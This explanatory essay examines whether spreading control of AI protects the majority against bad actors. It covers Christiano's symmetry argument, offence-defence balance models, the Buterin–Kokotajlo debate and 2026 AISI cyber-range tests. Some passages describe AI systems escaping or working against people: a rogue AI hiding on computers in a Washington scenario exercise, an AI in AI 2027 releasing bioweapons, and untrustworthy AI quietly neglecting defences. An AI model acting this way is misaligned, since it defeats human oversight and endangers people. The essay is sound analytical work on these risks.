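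Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage. Once people have set aside what they intend to invest, both funds can grow at the same rate, so the bad actors' share rises once and then stays constant. If one fund kept growing faster, the gap would compound. The majority could also recover some of the loss by taxing savers. He expects most of what people want in the short term to be compatible with defence and with gathering resources, which seems right for goods such as hospitals and secure software.

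He is more worried about scruples. If the quickest way to grow rich is fraud or intimidation, the majority could do the same but won't want to. He thinks such strong scruples probably break the assumption unless the majority can agree to crush anyone who lacks them.

Unity can be an advantage too. Taylor divides the majority into 99 groups, each as effective as the hostile one, but 99% of humanity will not form 99 disciplined organisations. People with simple, explicit goals can agree on a joint plan more easily, while people who haven't decided what they want need some way to govern whatever they produce together. Christiano thought this was mainly a worry about AI systems, and that this advantage was unlikely to make groups of humans united by explicit values a major force.

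The arithmetic partly supports him. If every unit of the bad principals' resources accomplishes *m* times as much as a unit of the majority's, a minority with share *s* ends up with

*m* × *s* / (*m* × *s* + 1 − *s*).

If unity makes the bad 1% three times as effective, their influence rises only to about 3%. But separate advantages multiply, so if this minority also invests ten times as large a fraction of its resources, it has an *m* of 30, which raises its influence from 1% to 23%.

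Christiano suggested several ways for the majority to act with more unity. People could divide the proceeds of joint ventures fairly, delegate to parties they trust, vote to overrule certain uses of shared resources, or hold lotteries in which the winner controls the pooled influence. These methods work best among people who broadly trust each other. A lottery among strangers would be a poor idea for a society worried about bad principals, since it would give each bad principal a chance of winning control of the pooled influence.

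Persuasion, unlike spending and unity, can change the size of the minority. If an AI serves whatever its user wants, an attacker can redirect it by changing what the user wants, without touching the software. People could protect themselves by talking to others only under tightly controlled conditions, but few would accept living that way. Christiano also thought it might be easier to win people over to a simple ideology than to more complicated values. If so, advocates of complicated values could not match the ideology's growth.

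A would-be ruler with a simple, appealing cause could gain a great deal from unequal persuasion. Somebody who wants to kill everyone would find it much harder to win people over, and an extorter needs fear more than converts. The bad principals' own followers are also open to persuasion. So unequal persuasion is mainly a danger where a domineering movement looks attractive, as when an ideology turns many principals bad at once.

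### When the total can shrink

Taylor's theorem concerns how players divide a fixed total. If some actions can destroy the total, matching them may be worse than not matching them.

Suppose a dangerous experiment doubles the resources of whoever runs it but has a 2% chance of killing everybody. A bad principal with 1% of the world's resources runs it anyway. If 99 other groups hold the rest and each responds by running its own experiment, the chance that all 99 end safely is 0.98⁹⁹, or about 14%. If the benefit is knowledge, the majority might do better by running the experiment once and sharing the results. If the benefit comes from skipping precautions every day, there is nothing to share, and cautious people have to either take the same risk or fall behind.

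Finnveden added that a small group has less reason to spend resources on protection against extinction, because it benefits just as much from what larger groups spend. It can use the resources it saves to gain influence.

Christiano did not think recklessness was a big problem, because killing everyone by accident is much harder than doing it on purpose. He thought that fewer people want to kill everyone than are reckless, but not by enough to outweigh that difference in difficulty. This does little to help the argument for spreading control of AI, which has to deal with the people who would do it on purpose. Dai pointed out that these people deserved their own place on the list, and Christiano agreed that people who want a barren universe have an advantage.

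In Christiano's example of human fragility, an AI that cares only about making paperclips threatens to release an engineered plague or ruin the ecosystems people depend on, neither of which would hurt the AI. Human attackers would be vulnerable to both. This should restrain would-be rulers and extorters, unless they have a vaccine or a shelter ready, but it doesn't restrain a destroyer who is willing to die. The majority could in principle release the same kind of plague, but doing so would not protect it from the first one.

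For the extreme case, Christiano suggested storing people in some form and reviving them after the danger had passed. He thought this was workable but almost certainly won't be necessary, and that most people would be very unhappy with a world where it was.

### Whether a careful user can keep up

Wei Dai's main objection was that an AI cannot both defer to its user and compete with a ruthless planner. Christiano wanted AI systems to be corrigible, meaning roughly that they keep their users informed and in control. But users misjudge what will be valuable later, and an AI that defers to them will act on their mistakes. Dai suspected that Christiano was using a vague idea of the user's "short-term preferences", interpreting it narrowly to argue that an AI was safe and broadly to argue that it was competitive.

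Christiano replied that the user would ask the AI to make money while keeping the user in control of the business, or simply to acquire influence that the user could direct later, rather than decide that car companies are profitable and tell the AI to start one. The AI would do the planning, using everything it knew about which resources are useful. If the user thought that rivals were collecting more useful resources, the AI would serve the user best by doing what the rivals were doing. By preferences, he meant what users would want on reflection, which may differ from what they say at the time.

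Dai objected that people may know a rival has a better plan and still be unable to match it while staying in charge. In Dai's example, someone playing chess against a superhuman program may realise that it is getting the better position but have no way to respond except to let another program choose every move. Christiano said he wouldn't have time to continue, and the two never settled the question.

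The objection is somewhat weaker when the minority is human, because a bad principal's AI also defers to a fallible user. The two sides may still differ in how much they are willing to delegate. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a post on the blog The Real AI, argues that people who insist on AI that predictably follows simple orders might lose to an opponent that has handed over the whole war effort to AI. A bad principal might do so without hesitation, while a hospital or a ministry would want somebody to approve each important step. These approvals should be only a small disadvantage when both sides are investing over several years, but they could be a large one during a cyberattack that lasts a few minutes.

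### A first strike that nobody sees coming

Matching also fails if the hostile group can eliminate everyone else, because nobody would be left to respond after a successful attack. A small group with that ability would hide, prepare and strike once. The majority has an equally good strategy in principle, destroying the group first with overwhelming force, but it cannot do this without knowing that the group exists.

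Christiano did consider attacks of this sort, and he discussed fragility and recklessness as ways for the assumption to fail. Whether such failures are likely depends on which weapons are possible and how well defences work, which the symmetry argument does not settle.

Taylor's theorem covers a game in which whoever strikes first takes everything. If all 100 players decide to strike as soon as they can, each has a 1% chance of winning, so the coalition of 99 keeps 99% of the *expected* influence, as the theorem requires. But one player destroys all the others, and the 99% is only the chance that the survivor belonged to the coalition. Most decent people would reject that policy even if their side was very likely to win.

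Nuclear powers have tried to avoid this outcome by making sure they can retaliate after an attack. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani discuss whether AI could undermine that ability. Some theorists think it could, by locating and destroying all of a rival's weapons at once, disabling the networks that command them, or improving missile defence. Retaliation also requires the victim to know who attacked, and the threat of it may not deter people whose aim is destruction.

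A minority can hide for a long time even from a majority that knows it has an enemy. The post on The Real AI describes a scenario exercise in Washington in which an AI openly went rogue and the players shut down AI servers around the world. Securing everything took them months, and by then a very capable system was hiding on a few computers. The players, who had also switched off the AI systems that might have competed with it, largely agreed that it would win. The exercise is weak evidence about who would win, because its result reflects what the players believed and it involved a rogue AI rather than a human group. Still, a majority in that position has to find its opponent before its greater resources are of much use.

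### Stopping a minority instead of matching it

Near the end of his post, Christiano remarks that "a majority can simply stop a minority from doing something bad". A city, for example, responds to arson by arresting the arsonist rather than burning down their neighbourhood. If the majority can stop dangerous uses of AI in a similar way, it can keep its scruples, avoid reckless experiments and hold a minority well below its proportional share.

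To stop a minority, the majority has to find out about the plan in time to act. This is easiest when the plan needs a lot of hardware or years of growth. The majority also needs a way to intervene. A company that runs an AI service can close an account, but if the minority uses an open-weight model, the authorities have to find the person or the hardware.

The majority must also agree on what counts as an offence and who may act against it. Lamport, Shostak and Pease showed that a group can agree despite a few liars, but the generals in their problem already knew which question they were deciding. A majority that can act together can also abuse its power. In Taylor's number-picking game, a united majority takes almost everything from the people outside it, whether or not they are bad.

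## Attack and defence when both sides have the same AI

If a well-meaning majority controls 99% of the world's AI power and a bad minority controls the rest, the majority has 99 times as much. That is more than enough if protecting something takes ten times as much AI power as attacking it, but far too little if it takes a thousand times as much. Whether the majority can stop an attack therefore depends on this ratio, the offence-defence balance, which may differ from one domain to the next.

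### Where the idea comes from

Political scientists developed the concept of the offence-defence balance to explain wars. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) wrote that offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy another state's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. He was studying the security dilemma, in which a state that arms only to protect itself frightens its neighbours, who arm in response and leave everyone less safe. The dilemma is worse when offence has the advantage, because a state that waits may lose everything. Later theorists expressed the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces that defend it.

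Jervis's second variable was whether states can tell preparations for attack from preparations for defence. Together, the two variables produce four situations.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Attack and defence look alike | The most dangerous case: even peaceful states arm and may strike first | Peaceful states alarm each other, but all of them can be secure at once |
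| Attack and defence look different | Aggression is tempting, but others can see it coming | The safest case |

Many AI tools belong in the top row. A program that finds software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders, which is why *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that developing AI for defence may speed up offence. An air filter belongs in the bottom row because it protects people but can't be used to attack them.

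Shifting the balance a little towards defence does not always help. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They fare best when defence has a large advantage, but worst when offence has a moderate one, because deterring an attack then takes large armies and any war is large. When offence has a large advantage, wars are likely but tend to be short and do little damage. This last result doesn't apply to someone with a pathogen, whose attack could be both easy and extremely destructive.

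### What happens when both sides invest more

If everyone gets better AI, both sides can put more effort into attack and defence. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe studied how this changes the balance using contest success functions, which are formulas that calculate a conflict's outcome from each side's investment. In simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit software flaws, offence gained when both sides invested more from a low level, and defence gained once investment was high enough. They called this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

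Imagine a program with 100 flaws. An attacker and a defender each independently find a fraction *x* of them, and the defender repairs every flaw they find. The attacker is left with the flaws that only the attacker found, which on average number 100 × *x* × (1 − *x*).

| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use, on average | Chance the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | over 99.9% |
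| 50% | 25 | practically 100% |
| 90% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 99% | about 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 9.5% |

When both sides know little, extra searching mostly finds flaws the defender has missed. An article in War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, describes the same process and its end point, at which the defender has found every flaw and the attacker has none left to exploit. The same arithmetic applies to a border with 100 crossings, if each side has the same number of soldiers and the invaders choose their crossings without knowing where the guards are. With ten soldiers on each side, nine invaders get through on average. With 50 on each side, 25 get through, and with 100, none do.

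The last column of the table is less reassuring, because it shows that if the attacker needs only one flaw, a defender who finds 99% of them will probably still miss one that the attacker can use.

A large majority can do much better than this by sharing what it finds. Suppose 99 defenders use the same program, which has 100 flaws, and each defender finds only 10% of them. If they search independently, then share and fix what they find, the chance that all of them miss a given flaw is about 0.003%, so a lone attacker who also finds 10% will almost certainly have no flaw left to use. If the defenders don't share, the attacker will have about nine usable flaws against each of them.

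If attackers and defenders use the same AI, they are likely to find many of the same flaws, which helps a defender who searches first. But an attacker who concentrates all their computing power on one target may still find a flaw that a busy defender missed.

New flaws can prevent defenders from ever finding every flaw. If each update adds 20 flaws and the developer catches 90% of them before release, that still leaves two per update that an attacker might find.

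Slow repair is worse, because the attacker can use every flaw they have found until it is repaired, even if the defender has found it too. When each side finds 99% of the flaws, the attacker can use 99 flaws instead of one. On a machine whose owner never installs repairs, better AI on both sides raises the number of usable flaws from ten to 99.

Some owners may never invest in defence. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result matters in practice only if companies spend money on defence. When the two sides work under equal conditions, attack may have no inherent advantage. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) compared AI agents attacking and defending the same targets at the same time, and found no statistically significant difference under strict criteria that required defenders to keep their services running. The experiment left out the slow repairs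 and uneven budgets of real organisations.

Other domains may have no finite pool to exhaust. Nobody has a list of all possible pathogens or all possible ways to deceive people. In a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, host Rob Wiblin suggested that contests between machines might favour defence because people can change software almost at will once they find a weakness in it. They cannot change the human body as easily, so they have to rely on indirect methods such as vaccines.

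An attacker's advantage can also grow as both sides improve. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models a race in which attackers and defenders both keep getting better AI. In the model, attackers start with an advantage in causing rare, system-wide losses, and this advantage compounds. The study concludes that only structural prevention, in place before an attack, reduces the irreversible part of the risk. The model covers finance, but it shows that improvements on both sides don't always help attackers first and defenders later.

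### Who is ready first

Even if defence would win eventually, an attack may come before it is ready. This is central to the polarity problem, the question of whether very capable AI will leave one dominant power or several. A simple model of the problem uses three periods of time. *A* is how long the leader takes to prepare an attack that permanently disables anyone without a defence, *D* is how long a rival takes to prepare that defence, and *L* is how far the rival lags behind the leader. The leader attacks as soon as possible, and wins if

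*A* < *L* + *D*.

If the leader needs 30 days to prepare an attack and a rival needs 20 to prepare a defence, a rival who is five days behind will be ready on day 25 and survive, but one who is 15 days behind won't be ready until day 35, which is too late. The leader always wins if defence takes longer to prepare than attack, or if the rival's lag is longer than the time needed to prepare the attack. The time each side takes to develop the AI makes no difference if it is the same for both.

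The model describes AI systems that seek power for themselves, but the arithmetic is the same for systems that serve people. Each principal has their own lag behind the leader, and in the example only rivals within ten days of the leader survive. If 100 rivals have lags spread evenly over a year, about three will survive. Those three might prevent the leader from ruling the world, but the other 97 have no protection of their own. Adding principals therefore helps prevent a takeover if some of them are close to the leader, but it does nothing for those further behind.

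If 5% of principals are bad and they are no better at developing AI than anyone else, the leader will be decent 95% of the time, so the lag will usually help the majority. A bad principal who is *L* behind cannot attack until *L* + *A*, so a defender who starts immediately is safe if *D* is shorter than *L* + *A*.

The argument for giving defenders early access, as Zuckerberg proposes for the government, is that it gives them time to prepare before attackers have the same model. Suppose an attack takes four months to prepare and a defence takes nine. If the defender gets the model six months before the attacker does, the defence is ready a month before the attack. If the developer releases the model to everybody at once, the attack comes five months before the defence is ready.

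The model leaves out some of the leader's options, such as spying on rivals or sabotaging their defences. These would make a lag more dangerous than the formula suggests.

### Buterin's case for defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, wants people to change the balance between attack and defence by choosing which technologies to develop first. He calls this "d/acc", short for defensive acceleration, though he says the *d* can also mean decentralisation, democracy or differential. He told 80,000 Hours that free societies do better where defence is easy, and gave the example of Switzerland, whose mountains protected it during the Second World War.

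His list covers protection against disease, hacking and deception, as well as large-scale physical protection such as local supplies of power and food. He is cautious even about weapons meant for defence, because someone might start making them to help Ukraine and find a year later that people are using them in a very different war. In Jervis's terms, he prefers technologies that are hard to use for attack.

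Disease is Buterin's most detailed example. In the interview, he imagined a virus that kills 45% of the people it infects and spreads from each of them to 18 others. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) estimated that cleaner air could cut transmission fourfold, immediate testing and quarantine threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system 1.5-fold. Together, these would cut transmission 18-fold, so each case of his imagined virus would infect one other person, just enough to stop an outbreak from growing. In the interview, he had said that air filtering would at least halve transmission. If it only halved transmission and the other two estimates held, each case would still infect two people.

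These figures also depend on nearly everyone adopting the measures. If each measure independently covered only half of the contacts that could spread the virus, the three together would cut transmission by a factor of about 2.9. Each case would then infect about six others, and the outbreak would grow quickly. Buterin complained in the interview that governments were neglecting such measures, even though the measures required no authoritarian powers and would cost perhaps $5 billion at most.

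He acknowledges that he is more optimistic about computer security than most experts. If developers and attackers have the same excellent flaw-finding AI, developers can run it on their code before release, and attackers will find nothing afterwards. He expects flaws to persist where it is hard to specify what people want the software to do, and in products whose makers would rather add features than improve security. He argues that neither exception should apply to systems that keep people alive.

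He wants people to have AI that runs on their own devices and is loyal to them, so that anyone facing an extremely persuasive AI would have help resisting it from another that was only slightly less capable. He admits getting everyone to use such tools quickly would be very difficult, but thinks protecting politicians, officials and other important decision-makers might be enough.

### Kokotajlo's answers

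Buterin was replying to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of its two endings, an AI called Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons in mid-2030 and kills almost everyone. Buterin objected that the leading AI becomes almost godlike while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though people in the scenario cure cancer and ageing by 2029. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories and solar panels by 2030, the second strongest can install filters and sensors in buildings.

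He concluded that defence is unrealistic only when one actor gets far ahead of everyone else. He therefore thought it important to spread technology to maintain a balance of power, but did not think that open release was a good enough reason to speed up the most advanced AI. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agreed that opposing open-source AI has its own risks.

Many of his other answers apply only because nobody in his scenario learns how to make AI loyal. People cannot carry loyal AI assistants if none exist, and an untrustworthy AI could quietly neglect any defence that might stop it. These answers do not apply if everyone's AI follows its user's intentions.

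Kokotajlo's objection about timing still applies. He accepted that a rival with a friendly superintelligence could block any particular plan, including a biological attack, but he expected the leading companies to have merged with their competitors or driven them out of business by then. He thought a six-month lead would probably be too large to overcome, and said he would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier. Tom Davidson replied in the same discussion that a six-month lag seemed fine, because taking over and building large-scale physical infrastructure would both take years. In the polarity model, Davidson expects *A* to be long enough for a rival to catch up, while Kokotajlo fears it will be short.

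Kokotajlo also pointed out that a country can survive one kind of attack and still lose the war. Even if France's power grid and networks withstood superintelligent hacking, France would still face an army of robots built by the world's largest economies. This objection is most relevant to a ruler who already has an industrial base, because a small criminal group could not respond to secure software by sending an army.

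Buterin argued that defences against a biological attack don't have to be complete to deter a powerful AI, which would have a great deal to lose and so would hesitate if the attack had a high chance of even partly failing. The same reasoning may restrain someone who wants to rule. But someone who wants to cause mass death might be satisfied with an attack that partly failed and killed a tenth of the population.

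Buterin and Kokotajlo also disagreed about policing. Buterin said that defensive technology should "armor the sheep" more and "hunt down all the wolves" less, partly because a powerful AI could take over a central security system and use it to attack. Kokotajlo shared this preference but wasn't confident that armour would always be available, so he would decide case by case. He noted that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because it isn't feasible to give everyone enough body armour to make murder impossible.

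### Whether strong domains make up for weak ones

Wei Dai made a broader objection to Buterin's approach. As Wiblin summarised it on 80,000 Hours, AI will speed up research in every direction, and if even one of the resulting technologies strongly favours offence, that may be enough to cause extinction or destabilise the world. Buterin replied that "defence-dominant domains can compensate for offence-dominant domains". Cannons defeated castles, he said, but it isn't clear that physical warfare as a whole favours offence more than it did a thousand years ago. Nuclear weapons are hard to square with this, since countries have avoided nuclear attack mainly by threatening to retaliate.

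Whether strong defences can make up for weak ones depends on whether an attacker has to get past all of them or only one. Suppose there are four defences, and each independently stops 80% of attempts. If an attack has to get past all four, it succeeds 0.16% of the time. If each defence guards a different route and the attacker can try every route, the attacker succeeds 59% of the time. If one route has no defence, the attacker can get through however strong the other three defences are.

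Many real plans for an attack have several stages. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon may need to steal data, buy materials, avoid the police and release the pathogen where it will spread. Better computer security could stop them at the first stage. Buterin similarly said that fixing cybersecurity would prevent every disaster that requires an AI to hack something. But it would not protect anyone from a pathogen made without hacking.

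This type of compensation helps more against would-be rulers, who have to win in several domains, than against destroyers, who may have to win in only one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

Defenders are also handicapped because they usually have to obey the law. A security company may be allowed to act only on its clients' computers, and a police force generally has to wait for a crime and stay within its own territory. An attacker can steal money and computing power or operate from another country. However, defenders can openly hire staff, raise money and ask the authorities for help. Wider powers would remove some of the handicap, but a bad official could abuse them.

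### The historical record

These arguments suggest that a new technology could badly upset the balance between attack and defence, but some writers think history shows otherwise. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* examines Tabarrok's case for this view, which relies mainly on a graph of deaths in war from 1400 to 2013, adjusted for population. The death rate varies widely from year to year but has no clear long-run trend. It was similar in 1640 and 1940, even though soldiers had gone from fighting with swords and horses to fighting with tanks and aircraft.

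Computing and biology seem to fit the same pattern. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, but when Tabarrok made his case, defenders had kept cyberattacks from overwhelming the internet economy. Sequencing a human genome became about a million times cheaper without any noticeable change in the frequency or severity of biological attacks. One possible explanation is that attackers also have to defend themselves. An invading army has to hold the land it takes, and hackers have to protect their own computers, so a technology that makes attack easier also makes attackers more vulnerable.

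The war graph uses a logarithmic scale, on which a rise from one death per 100,000 people to ten looks the same as a rise from ten to 100. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* agrees with critics that this makes the record look more stable than it was, though it accepts that the lack of a long-run trend is interesting. Its more basic objection is that deaths in conflict do not measure the offence-defence balance. When attack becomes easier, states may arm more heavily, find allies or take more care to avoid war, so the death rate can stay the same even if the balance has changed. The graph also does not show large shifts in military history. Castles favoured defenders until cannons could break them, and machine guns and barbed wire favoured defenders until tanks could cross the trenches.

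The graph is even less informative about lone attackers. Rapid-fire guns and modern explosives have greatly increased the number of people one person can kill in a few minutes, but killings by lone attackers barely affect death rates from war. The proposed explanation for stability also doesn't apply to people who only want to destroy, since they may have nothing to defend. The record is decent evidence that new technology seldom lets one state easily conquer the rest, but it is weak evidence that individuals will remain unable to cause a catastrophe.

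### Making attack risky for the attacker

Miotti's warning that an attacker needs to get lucky only once applies less well to attackers who have to stay hidden through every stage of their preparations, because defenders may need to notice them only once. If attackers are likely enough to be discovered and the consequences for them are bad enough, attack can be a bad choice even where it is technically easier than defence, and a world with many powers can remain stable without one ruler over all of them.

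An attacker who gains *G* from success and loses *C* if caught will go ahead only if

(1 − *q*) × *G* > *q* × *C*,

where *q* is the chance of getting caught. If the loss is ten times the gain, a chance of one in 11 is enough to make the attack unprofitable. The chance of discovery should also rise with the size of an attack. With 50 accomplices, each of whom independently has a 2% chance of exposing the plan, the probability that at least one does so is 64%.

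Intent-aligned AI could remove much of this protection. An AI that does the work of the 50 accomplices and reliably follows one person's wishes won't inform on that person. Defenders would then need other ways to notice the preparations, such as monitoring sales of dangerous materials or the use of very large amounts of computing power.

For a destroyer who expects to die in the attack, *C* is close to zero, so the chance of getting caught afterwards does little to deter them. Detection can still stop that person, but only if it leads to an arrest before they release a pathogen.

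## What is known about AI in cyber and biological attack and defence

The time defenders have depends on how fast AI can carry out an attack, how soon attackers get AI as good as the defenders', and how long repairs take. Researchers quantified all three for cybersecurity during 2026, but they have much less evidence for biology, and the best of it concerns older models.

### Attacks on simulated networks

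The newest figures on attack come from *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026 by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. Both OpenAI models named in the title took over its hardest range in every run they completed, while an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

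Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the network has separate sections for office work, administration and research, and that its machines run automatic protection. The models started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to gain administrative control of the research section. AISI had planted a route for the attacker in an earlier range, but this time the models had to find their own. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired the tools they needed.

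| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (weakly defended) | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (undefended) | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened) | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

No model had completed even The Last Ones until Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so in April 2026. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Twelve successes in 12 runs are strong evidence about this network, though still compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%. They are much weaker evidence about other networks.

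The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had disabled the safeguards that make the public versions refuse such work. No human or AI security team was watching for intruders, and one important Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. AISI also made a mistake in setting up the network, so the models began "from a position of assumed compromise", according to an AISI passage quoted by Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The result is therefore better evidence of what AI can do once it is inside a network than of how easily it can get in.

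Other features of the test probably held the models back. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026), and a larger budget or a human guide might have improved the results. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes him warning that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

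The attacks were also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At the lower price, someone with $10,000 could attack about 60 networks. Each network's owner could pay the same $168 to test it first, and the argument for distributing AI relies on this symmetry. But the owner then has to repair what the test finds. If each of the 60 owners independently has a 90% chance of finishing the repairs in time, there is a 99.8% chance that at least one will not. An attacker who will accept any victim therefore has a much easier task than one who wants a particular victim.

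### How quickly the skill grows

AISI also tracks progress with a set of smaller, self-contained problems in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness. It estimates how long each problem would take a human expert, then calculates the length of problem that a model solves 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. At the first rate the length grows 2.8-fold in a year, and at the second 5.9-fold. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had done substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI couldn't tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

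By then the problems had become too easy to measure the best models well. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and also solved the sixth once AISI lifted its limit on how much text the model could process. The limit keeps results comparable over the years, but those results understate what a model can do with more resources.

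The estimated human times are another source of error, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the problems and relied on expert guesses for the rest. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model is left out. It is also close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculated for ordinary programming from results by METR, a research non-profit that measures AI systems.

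None of these figures measures the offence-defence balance, because attackers and defenders can use the same skill. Whether defenders benefit depends on whether they get the skill first and how they use it.

### How far open models trail

A developer cannot cut off people who have downloaded open weights, so the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an equally capable open one is a rough measure of the head start defenders can get.

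In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two open Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, reached a compatible result for general abilities. It judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, similar overall to a closed OpenAI model from December 2025.

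Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies found an even smaller gap. In their tests, GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating security incidents and discovering flaws. These skills are narrower than taking over a network, so the results don't contradict AISI's. But they suggest that the lead may be shortest in finding flaws, where defenders most need it.

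If the length of problem that models can solve doubles every 4.7 months, open models' lag of four to seven months means that the best closed models can handle problems 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open ones can. This gives a defender with privileged access a real but modest advantage. The advantage would be larger if the best models are now improving faster, as the results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 suggest they may be.

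Open models are also attractive to an attacker because, as The Decoder notes, they are much cheaper to run and users can easily get around their safeguards. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so a lag of four to seven months would put an open equivalent between January and April 2027. Haigh expects one sometime in 2027.

### What early access has repaired so far

The largest public test of giving defenders a head start is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic began in April 2026. Anthropic let selected companies use its model Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their own software, and also used the model to search open-source software. As of 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects and knew of 97 flaws that maintainers had fixed, according to its published running count, as copied by the security mailing list Openwall (2026).

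VulnCheck, a security company, counted again five months into the project. By then maintainers had repaired 202 flaws, and another 2,096 were waiting. Since May, the number of repairs had risen by 105 and the waiting list had grown by about 600. At that rate of repair, maintainers would need almost six years to clear the list, even if nobody added to it. VulnCheck's percentages imply that the AI had produced about 26,000 findings in all, and that fewer than a tenth had reached a maintainer, because people still had to check each one before sending it on.

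Maintainers repaired a somewhat larger share of serious flaws. As of Anthropic's first update, according to an account on longform.social, they had repaired 75 of the 530 most severe flaws reported to them, or 14%. Several told Anthropic that they were already short of time because they were receiving so many poor AI-generated bug reports, and some asked it to report more slowly. The shortage of human attention limited repairs, and more use of AI by attackers makes that shortage worse.

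In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier suspected something was wrong with the data because so few flaws had been repaired. He criticised Anthropic for withholding the details outsiders would need to check, and denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right about the models, the head start was smaller than Anthropic's account implies, because other people could already have found the same flaws.

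The open-source count may also understate defenders' overall progress, because it leaves out the flaws that Anthropic's partner companies fixed in their own products. A large company can assign paid engineers to fix flaws, and some well-supported open-source projects can keep up too. The head of the NCSC, Richard Horne, said in November that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand in a month.

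By convention, security researchers keep a new flaw secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a fix becomes available if that comes sooner. Anthropic follows this convention, which gives users time to update before attackers learn of the flaw. But secrecy helps only if attackers don't find the flaw themselves, and an open model as good as Mythos Preview could find many of the same ones. Since an attack may take less than a day, defenders have to find a flaw, fix it and install the fix within roughly the four to seven months by which open models lag. The best-staffed organisations can do that, but after five months of Glasswing, more than 90% of the findings in open-source software had not reached the people who could fix them.

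### After the repair exists

A security update protects only the people who install it. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports the NCSC as saying that even groups linked to hostile states often break in through flaws that an available update would fix. Haigh now advises organisations to fix flaws within hours instead of days. An organisation that takes a month to install an update gives attackers a month to study it, work out which flaw it fixes and use that flaw, and AI makes that study quicker.

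Many break-ins don't need a software flaw. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that 88% of the incidents at large organisations in the NCSC's annual review began in one of four ways, including deceiving staff with fake messages and misusing genuine accounts. The future Zuckerberg describes, in which most code is verifiably secure, would still leave organisations open to such attacks, since even flawless code lets in someone who has an employee's password.

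Some repairs take years even when everyone agrees on them, so a head start of a few months makes little difference. In early December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the internet company Cloudflare jointly warned that advances in AI could undermine the encryption that protects communications. According to LBC's *UK public transport network 'at risk'*, about 70% of British internet traffic already has a stronger form of encryption. Horne wants large organisations to finish the remaining work, which is on their internal networks, by January 2031.

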